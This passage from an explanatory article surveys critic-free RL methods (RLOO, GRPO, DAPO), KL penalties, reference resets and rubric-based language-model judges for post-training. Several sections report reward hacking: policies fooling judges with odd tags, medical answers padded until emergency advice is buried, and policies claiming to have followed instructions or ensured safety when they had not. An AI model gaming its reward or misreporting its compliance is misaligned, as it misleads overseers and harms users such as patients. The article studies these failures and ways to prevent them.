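|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | No | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running average | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
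| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows comes closest to isolating the critic's effect. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average, which removes the critic, raised the win rate by 0.3 to 3 points. The method in the fourth row also has a critic but beat PPO by 3 to 20 points, so much of PPO's deficit must come from its other parts or from how the researchers tuned it.

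The PPO run on Llama seems to have gone wrong. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so the 32-point gap may be weak evidence about PPO in general. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested the checkpoints with the highest reward and didn't study over-optimization. Their results support removing the critic but don't show how RLOO behaves when training continues for too long against a flawed reward.

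### GRPO: the group's mean and spread

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known method without a critic. DeepSeek's researchers dropped the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy, and because it is hard to train a network to be accurate at every token when only the last one gets a score.

In GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

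advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four responses score 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, and their standard deviation is the square root of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4, or about 2.24.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −4 | −3 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 5.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.45 |
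| 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.34 |

Including a response's own score in the mean makes little difference, because it shrinks every advantage by the same proportion, here a quarter. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the scores were 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, the RLOO advantages would be ten times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same. GRPO therefore updates the policy as strongly on a group of nearly equal responses as on one with large differences. If the small gaps are only noise in a judge's scores, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it would from real differences. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, which makes it almost the same as RLOO.

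GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip, but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, so that it doesn't complicate the advantages. For each token, DeepSeek's researchers estimate the divergence as:

KL_t = π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t) − log [π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t)] − 1

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. If the probabilities are swapped, the estimate is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. The plain log-ratio used in PPO would be 0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. Both estimates have the same average over tokens drawn from the policy, but the new estimate is never negative.

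In the main run, a policy with 7 billion weights wrote 64 responses to each math question, and a reward model scored them. The KL coefficient was 0.04. The policy was updated once per batch, so its ratio to the old policy was always 1 and the clip had no effect. The final model solved 88.2% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark and 51.7% of the harder problems in MATH. DeepSeek kept the method for its large general-purpose model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

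### What a team pays for removing the critic

The first drawback of removing the critic is the loss of credit assignment for individual tokens. In the three-token PPO example, the advantages computed with the critic were 0.43, 0.35 and 0.05. Under RLOO or GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a 500-token solution goes wrong at token 300, the update also makes the 299 correct tokens before the error less probable. Other responses partly offset this because correct opening steps also appear in successful solutions, but the policy needs many samples to distinguish those steps from the errors that follow them.

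*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that recovers some of the per-token detail lost by removing the critic. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. This version still needs no critic, but it requires building a reward model that can score unfinished solutions.

The second drawback is the need for extra responses. Lambert notes that teams often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt. A team can keep the total constant by using fewer prompts, for example four responses to each of 128 prompts instead of one to each of 512, but then each batch covers fewer tasks.

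Every response also needs a score. Scoring 64 responses per question is practical with a reward model, but a judge that reasons in writing may need as much computation as the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 4 to 8 billion weights using GRPO and eight responses per prompt. They used four machines with eight GPUs each for the policy and another four for the reasoning judge. The judge with 8 billion weights wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, and training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

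Judging responses in pairs can take several times as much computation as scoring each one separately. When the judge compared pairs, Liu and colleagues defined a response's reward as its share of wins against the rest of its group. Eight responses require eight separate scores or 28 pairwise comparisons, and training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware. Removing the critic can therefore save memory and still increase the total computation for a run that uses a judge.

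### Why DAPO dropped the KL penalty

After the critic, the reference model is the next candidate for removal. Its weights stay fixed during training, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that it can still take a lot of compute because it has to process every response in full. If the KL coefficient is 0, the system doesn't need to load the reference model.

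*DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities, removed the reference model from a modified version of GRPO for mathematics. Each round had 512 questions with 16 responses per question, and a response could be up to 20,480 tokens long. A reference model would have had to process up to 168 million tokens per round.

The researchers gave a different reason for leaving out the reference model. They argue that RLHF aims to change a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model that learns to reason at length has to move far away, so limiting that movement is unnecessary. They also didn't use a reward model, because policies tend to exploit one. Instead, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and −1 otherwise. This left the policy as the only model in the RL stage.

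The pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B, after training with DAPO, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper's plain GRPO run reached 30%, and an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base reached 47% after twice as many training steps. The paper attributes the rise from 30% to 50% to five other changes and never compares runs with and without the KL penalty, so these figures aren't evidence for dropping it.

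The largest of the five gains, from 42% to 50%, came from fixing a weakness of group baselines. When all 16 responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the question adds nothing to the gradient. DAPO discards such questions and samples more until the batch is full. The remaining groups can be very informative. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26.

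DAPO also raised the clip's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to about 0.012 before the clip removed its gradient, so unlikely tokens gained probability slowly and the policy's responses became nearly identical. DAPO thus loosened both limits on how far the policy could move, the clip within a round and the KL penalty over the whole run.

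### The case for keeping the reference model, or resetting it

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also trained with program-checked rewards and no KL penalty, while the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty for long training runs, reporting that it kept the policy's responses varied and reduced overfitting to misleading rewards. The paper responds that the argument for removing the penalty often applies to base models with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is where DAPO started. A pretrained model has to change a lot to become a reasoning model, while an SFT model has more learned ability to lose by changing.

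They also found that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, the penalty can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. To prevent this, they periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimizer. *DeepSeekMath* had already included reference model resets in an iterative version of GRPO, which also retrained the reward model on new responses.

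When the reference model is reset between stages, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not in total. Training to the optimum under the penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. Each stage after a reset multiplies it by the same factor again, so i stages with penalty β have the same optimum as one stage with penalty β/i. In the earlier example, where B scores 0.1 higher than A, the first stage takes A from 10 times as probable as B to about 3.7 times. A second stage would reduce that to about 1.4 times, and after a third, B would be about twice as probable as A.

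In the gradient-regularization experiments, resets worked better than a smaller β, although by this formula the two should do equally well. The researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with a reward model, and judged quality with a stronger "gold" reward model. Resets raised a 1-billion-weight policy's win rate over the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched them. Two of the other three policies also improved, by 8 and 16 points, and the fourth stayed about the same. The researchers think that training each stage well past the point where the reward levels off settles the policy in a region where the reward model is more accurate. Training for that long takes many more gradient steps.

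*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for resets. A policy can lose coverage, meaning that the best responses become too unlikely for it to find. A fixed reference doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is too weak to protect coverage. With periodic resets, the policy keeps its coverage and reaches the optimum, provided each stage gets close enough to its own solution. But this is the optimum for the reward used in training, so the theorem doesn't protect against a wrong reward.

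*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trained models to reason in other languages and found that performance fell substantially without the penalty and resets. The test removed both at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

The evidence for the KL penalty is clearer when the reward model is trained. The gradient-regularization work includes a test of canonical RLAIF, in which GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the comparisons and judged the final responses. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for a policy with 0.5 billion weights, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. Resetting the reference worked about as well as keeping it fixed for the two smaller policies and worse for the largest.

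*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the strength of the penalty, β, under a reward model and found that a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference, including those that improve responses. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies exploits of automatically checked rewards, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in a case where training without the penalty was already suppressing the exploit. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of honest and exploitative answers, so it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

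### The KL penalty under a judge

The argument for dropping the penalty depended on the reward being hard to exploit. A program that compares two integers returns the same result however unusual the reasoning looks, so the reward stays accurate even if the policy moves far from its starting point. A judge model scores the text of the response, so unusual text can lead to a wrong score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that even judges that check a list of written criteria can be exploited.

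The gradient-regularization researchers ran their grade-school math test with a program checking the answers as well as with the judge. The table gives the policies' accuracy on test problems:

| Policy | Checked by | Before RL | RL without penalty | RL with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | Program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion weights | Program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
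| 0.5 billion weights | Judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion weights | Judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one, which fits DAPO's choice. With the judge, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability without the penalty and improved by 18 points with it. The smaller policy's gain of 3.5 points is within the variation between runs. The researchers report repeated runs only for the smaller policy, so it is unclear whether the larger policy would collapse again. Even with the penalty, the larger policy ended 17 points lower with the judge than with the program.

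Liu and colleagues found no such benefit. They had gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, score about 164,000 responses to general requests, and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict those scores without writing out its reasoning. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B against this judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When gpt-oss-120b evaluated the policy's responses, reward hacking was similar at every KL weight. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings for reward models.

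The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. The brackets and invented tags that fooled the math judge are very improbable under the reference model, so they receive a large penalty. Exploits on open-ended requests may look more like ordinary text. The second judge had also learned to score from other models' responses, so it resembled a reward model and could become stale in the same way. It was also scoring responses to general requests, with no correct answer to compare them with.

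DAPO's argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to judges. Dropping the KL penalty was disastrous with one kind of judge, and keeping it didn't help with another kind. A team that uses a judge has good reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't replace an independent check on the judge's scores.

### Which roles remain

Published counts of the models in PPO differ because some leave out the source of the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four. Lambert counts three copies of the language model for PPO and two for GRPO. Srivastava and Aggarwal also list three for PPO. The table below counts the reward model or judge.

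Moving from PPO to GRPO without a KL penalty halves the number of roles, but a large judge can offset much of the memory saved. With a 7-billion-weight policy and a 70-billion-weight judge, the setup in the last row needs 266 GB, not counting working memory, and more than half of that is for the judge.

| Algorithm | Trained | Frozen, with a reward model | Frozen, with a judge | Roles in the RL stage |
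|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | Reference model, judge | 4 |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Reference model, judge | 3 |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Reference model, judge | 3 |
| GRPO without KL | Policy | Reward model | Judge | 2 |

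## 2025 and 2026: language-model judges as the reward

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers used language-model judges for tasks where a short program cannot check the response, such as giving medical advice. Such a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, as in DAPO. In the direct RLAIF experiments of 2023, the judge gave each response one overall score. The newer judges usually work from a rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria.

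Much of this work builds on *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in which Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to extend RL beyond tasks with automatically checkable answers. They gave every prompt its own rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) contrasts such rubrics with a constitution, whose principles apply to all prompts. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

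r(x, y) = w₁ × s(c₁, x, y) + w₂ × s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K × s(c_K, x, y)

Here c₁ to c_K are the criteria, w₁ to w_K are their weights, and s is the judge's score for response y on one criterion. The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give one overall score. GRPO is the most common algorithm among the methods Shan and Shao list, although some use PPO or DPO.

### One prompt, from rubric to update

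In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe a complete pipeline of this kind. Before training began, they had the open model GPT-OSS-120B write about 100,000 questions based on scientific and technical documents, each with a passage from its source and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria.

The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 32 responses to each of 64 questions in each round. A frozen model, GPT-OSS-20B, then scored each response on every criterion, giving it between zero and that criterion's full weight. The reward was the sum of these points divided by the total weight, so it lay between 0 and 1.

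Suppose the question is why salt lowers the freezing point of water, and the rubric has three criteria. An answer should explain how dissolved particles favor the liquid (5 points), state that the effect depends on the number of particles (3 points), and mention that the simple formula holds only for dilute solutions (2 points). With four responses instead of 32, the judge's verdicts might look like this:

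| Response | Explanation (5) | Number of particles (3) | Dilute solutions (2) | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.60 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −1.79 |

Bhattarai and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other responses, as in RLOO, and then divide by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, which is about 0.22 in the example. The update makes every token of A and B more probable and every token of C and D less probable. The policy learns only from the total score, so another response that scored 0.4 for different reasons would get the same advantage as C.

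Partial credit lets the policy learn even when no response is fully right. A program that only accepts or rejects would probably reject all four responses, making all the advantages 0. A rubric with three yes-or-no criteria can produce up to eight different rewards.

Several criteria can also reduce noise. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of:

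effective number of criteria = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Weights of 5, 3 and 2 give 100/38, or about 2.6, while three equal weights give 3. As with averaged labels, this reduces noise but not bias.

On held-out questions, the policy's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on answers from the same documents. But Bhattarai and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so they can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit quirks in that judge's scoring.

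Scores on outside benchmarks are better evidence. The policy improved from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The initial GPQA score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of that gain may come from answering in the expected format. The researchers ran the training only once.

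The RL stage used a policy, a reference model for a small KL penalty, and a judge. GPT-OSS-120B was used only before RL, like the labeler in canonical RLAIF. But it wrote criteria instead of comparing responses, and the judge, another language model, applied them in every round.

### A frozen general model

A general-purpose model can serve as the judge without further training, and it doesn't have to run on the training cluster. Bhattarai and colleagues put theirs on a separate server and had 32 parallel workers send responses to it.

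Each update used 64 questions with 32 responses each, so it required 2,048 calls to the judge, and these calls took up most of the running time. Each rubric had to be written only once, while judging happened in every round, so the researchers used a large model to write the rubrics and a smaller one to apply them.

Each of those calls covered all the criteria in a rubric. Some systems make a separate call for each criterion, which multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria.

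### A judge trained before RL

Smaller general models often have trouble applying a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei therefore trained a judge before using it. They worked on questions about images. They call their judge a generative reward model, meaning it writes its verdicts as text.

The researchers made the training data by having several leading models score sampled responses against rubrics, then taking the median score for each criterion. They used 18,251 responses for training and 1,000 for testing.

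| Judge | Criteria scored correctly | Responses with every criterion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| After RL on the judge | 95.0% | 87.3% |

"Correct" here means agreeing with the combined verdicts of the leading models. Much of the improvement came from learning to follow the procedure. Before training, the judge chose the right way to check a criterion 82% of the time, and after either kind of training, it always did. RL added little to what supervised fine-tuning had achieved.

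Yu and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model for images and text, with GRPO and no KL penalty, so this RL stage needed only two models, the policy and the judge. The policy's average on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. With a reward for the final answer alone, it rose to between 76.4 and 77.4. The gain from the rubrics is at most 1.7 points. All the trained scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks.

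This pipeline resembles canonical RLAIF because the judge is trained on larger models' labels before RL. The judge differs from an ordinary reward model mainly in reading the rubric along with the response, and it can become stale in the same way.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics and a judge to apply them. Both learned by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judge can write and run short Python programs, because language models are unreliable at tasks such as counting words. Of the larger model's example judgments, 59% included a program. The judge scores every response to a prompt against the same rubric, so the rubric writer runs only once per prompt.

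Companies publish less about their own judges. According to Shan and Shao's survey, DeepSeek reports using rubric-guided data and a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's developers list criteria such as creativity and coherence for chat data. Shan and Shao also name Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models trained with rubric-like criteria, but they note that companies often document these practices only in part. Outsiders therefore can't reliably count the models in these companies' RL stages.

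### A judge that changes along with the policy

A frozen judge can't improve as the policy does. The self-rewarding models of 2024 addressed this by using each new version of the policy as the next judge. A system can also update a separate judge during RL.

Training a judge takes as much memory as training a critic of the same size, so it would use up all the memory a team saved by removing the critic.

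Updating the judge also makes progress harder to measure. The judge may apply a criterion such as "mathematical accuracy" differently over time even if the wording stays the same, so a rising score could mean better answers or a more lenient judge. Shan and Shao warn that feedback loops can develop when the policy and its evaluation change together.

They propose scoring a fixed set of responses at regular intervals and computing:

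drift = 1 − correlation between the judge's current scores and its original scores

If the correlation falls to 0.8, the drift is 0.2. This number doesn't show whether the judge has become better or worse, so Shan and Shao suggest also comparing its scores with those of people or a strong frozen judge. They haven't tested the method. The method also wouldn't detect a judge raising all its scores by the same amount, because the correlation would stay at 1.

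Another option is to freeze the judge and let the criteria change. In EvoLM, a system the survey describes, rubrics became more specific during training. For example, the vague criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became a checkable statement that the answer is 144. A smaller judge can apply the specific criterion more easily, but whoever writes it has to know the answer.

### Small judges and probes

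Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how small a judge can be. They took Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and compared three ways of getting a verdict on a criterion:

- The model writes its verdict.
- The software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.
- A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

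The probe is a simple classifier that uses the language model's activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. Training changes only this classifier, not the language model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied the correct verdicts for training and testing.

On science questions, the probe worked much better than the other methods. The table uses macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal importance to met and unmet criteria:

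| Size of model | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The small model's activations contain information that its written verdicts don't reflect. The model's most common error was to accept a response that mentioned the right topic but left out what the criterion required. For example, one response to a question about energy in stars said only that hydrogen fuses into helium, when the criterion also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. The model accepted this response in its written verdict, but the probe rejected it.

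Xie and colleagues then used each of these judges to train a policy with 4 billion weights. Everything else stayed the same, including GRPO, the 1,600 training prompts and a small KL penalty. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 new prompts.

| Judge used as the reward | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6-billion probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
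| 1.7-billion probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4-billion probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8-billion probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8-billion written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The intervals for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe trains a better policy. The intervals also account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Another training run with the same judge might give a different result.

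The difference in time is much clearer. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with written verdicts. The time for the whole run fell less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because the system made many judge calls in parallel and the other steps took the same time. The GPT-4o labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

The 8-billion probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses but trained the weakest policy. In the eight groups of responses that Xie and colleagues examined late in training, the probe gave almost every response a reward of 1, and the standard deviation of rewards within a group averaged 0.0005. GRPO can still turn such small differences into full-sized advantages. One response from this policy contained repeated stray formatting, and GPT-4o scored it 0.

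GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and tested the policies, so the researchers added a blind human check. A person compared 100 pairs of answers, preferring the policy trained with the 1.7-billion probe in 72, the original model in 6, and neither in the other 22. This supports the gain over the original model, but the person didn't compare policies trained with different judges.

The four arrangements differ in what a team has to train and run:

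| Judge | When it is trained | During RL | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model (Bhattarai and colleagues) | Not for this task | Frozen, called on a separate server | 2,048 calls per update |
| Trained judge (Yu and colleagues) | Before RL | Used as a fixed scorer | Labels from several leading models for 18,251 responses, plus training |
| Judge updated with the policy | During RL | In memory and trained | 126 GB for 7 billion weights |
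| Probe (Xie and colleagues) | Only the classifier, before RL | Frozen, run locally | 500 labeled responses and 3.4 GB for 1.7 billion weights |

The memory figures again leave out working memory.

### What the judge reads

A judge can receive information that the policy doesn't have. Bhattarai and colleagues gave their judge the passage each question was based on, while the policy received only the question. The judge could then check facts it might not otherwise have been able to verify. The policy couldn't copy from the passage, so it had to learn to answer accurately without it.

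Extra information can also mislead a judge. If its input includes the correct answer, it may credit a response that never gives one. Yu and colleagues therefore limit their judge's input, and they divide the criteria into two types.

Some criteria concern a definite value, such as a time or a number. For these, the judge extracts the value from the response without being given the correct one, and a program compares the two. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's data were of this type. The remaining criteria depend on meaning, so the judge receives a written reference and gives no, half or full credit. The judge never receives the image, because it could use the image to work out the answer itself.

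To test these limits, the researchers created 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows how often the judge wrongly gave credit:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal limits | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge also gets the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
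| No limits, correct values included | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to compare values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, so a standard test would have missed the problem. Some of the increases are small for a sample of 250 responses, but all 12 comparisons go in the same direction. Even rare errors matter in RL, and the normal setup still accepted 18% of the responses designed to fool it.

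Despite these results, a reference can be useful to a judge, as when a source passage helps it check an explanation. The risk arises when the judge is given the correct value and only has to find it in the response. Bhattarai and colleagues didn't run a similar test, so it is unclear how often their judge credited a response with facts that appeared only in the passage.

Many systems write rubric criteria by comparing good and bad responses to the prompt. Liu and Wang argue that such a rubric may leave out a requirement that all the responses meet, or one that they all miss, because that requirement doesn't help to tell the responses apart. A later policy could then break the requirement without losing reward. Their own rubric writer is given only the instruction.

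### Higher rubric scores, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a policy can exploit even a rubric with reasonable criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO with a weighted-sum reward and no KL penalty. In each of 300 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, judged the responses during training.

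For the final test, a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned on detailed criteria for each question, which are similar to the criteria used in training. Physicians wrote the separate criteria for appropriateness, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| 4-billion-weight policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
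|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| RL with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| RL with grouped criteria and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training with the weighted sum, answers were four times as long and appropriateness had fallen by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911. The pattern was the same at both model sizes and in all three repeated runs.

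With a weighted sum, points for minor advice can make up for a missing decision. Telling a patient to drink water may earn as many points as recognizing an emergency, and it is much easier to learn. The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect.

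They also checked other explanations. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore appropriateness, so length alone wasn't the problem. Judges from two model families, given no rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Raising the KL penalty helped only when it was high enough to stop the policy from learning.

The result doesn't hold for every subject. When the researchers trained policies on writing tasks in the same way, both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time. For dialogue, both preferred it more than half the time, and for science they disagreed. Medicine may be especially vulnerable because a single decision can matter more than everything else in the answer.

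Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to incomplete rubrics. The medical experiment suggests that the weighted sum is another cause, because changing how the points were combined helped even when the criteria were identical.

### Ways to stop points from adding up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

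Suppose a rubric has one vital criterion and four easy ones, each worth 1 point. A long answer that meets only the easy ones gets 4 out of 5, or 0.8. A short answer that meets the vital criterion and two of the easy ones gets 0.6. If the three criteria the short answer meets form one group, the long answer gets none of the group's 3 points because it misses the vital criterion. Its score falls to at most 0.4, while the short answer, which is better, keeps its 0.6.

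Grouping restored 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the 4-billion-weight policy had lost. This was better than the weighted sum, but the policy was still less appropriate than before training. A simpler change, having the judge score the whole list at once, restored nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as grouping did.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on example answers released with the rubric dataset did surprisingly well. It gave similar coverage and left appropriateness above its original level, but it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, a drop that grouping did not cause. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that imitating good answers could match training on AI preferences, and the medical results suggest that rubric training is also worth comparing with imitation.

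Yu and colleagues prevent trade-offs by marking some criteria as essential. If a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its whole reward is 0. Liu and Wang instead separate hard rules from principles that allow degrees of quality:

score = number of hard rules met + (average principle score, from 0 to 100) / 101

A response that meets three hard rules scores at least 3, even if its style is terrible, while one that meets two scores at most 2.99. Good style therefore cannot make up for breaking a hard rule, although meeting one hard rule can make up for breaking another.

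These methods can't repair a bad verdict. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's words, for example by claiming to have ensured safety without doing so. Liu and Wang report a case of this even with the most accurate rubric judge they tested among those that compare responses in pairs. The policy trained on its verdicts with GRPO learned to assert that it had followed the instructions, and its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, fell below that of the untrained policy. One advantage of giving the judge tools is that such claims don't affect a program that counts the words in a response.

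Training the rubric writer with RL can cause a related problem. Liu and Wang rewarded their rubric writer when its rubrics led the judge to choose the preferred response. The judge's choices became more accurate, but the rubrics agreed less with those written by experts. A criterion can distinguish two responses without describing what the task requires.

### When a scalar reward model is still the better choice

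A trained reward model scores a response in one pass, however many qualities the score reflects, so it is faster than any of these judges. The probe in the experiment by Xie and colleagues also writes no text, but it needs a separate pass for each criterion, or about eight per response. The probe took 0.6 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 seconds for written verdicts.

A reward model also learns from comparisons, so nobody has to put quality into words. Bhattarai and colleagues advise against rubrics when quality is hard to divide into parts, when only experts could write the criteria, or when the judge calls would cost too much.

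The main advantage of a judge is that a team can change the criteria without new labels or retraining. The judge reads the rubric, so it applies a new criterion to the next batch. The team can also look up which criteria a response failed, whereas a reward model produces only a score.

This flexibility has limits. If every prompt has its own rubric, changing a general standard may mean rewriting thousands of rubrics. A trained judge may also be less accurate on unfamiliar criteria. When Xie and colleagues trained a probe on science rubrics and tested it on medical ones, its macro-F1 was 0.718, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics. The science probe was still useful, but a team that moves to a new subject may need new labels.

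Some developers use both a language-model judge and a reward model. According to Shan and Shao, the speech model Step-Audio-R1.5 was trained with rubrics for qualities such as following instructions and staying in character, and with preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. An RL run that combines rubrics with preference comparisons has to load or call both models.
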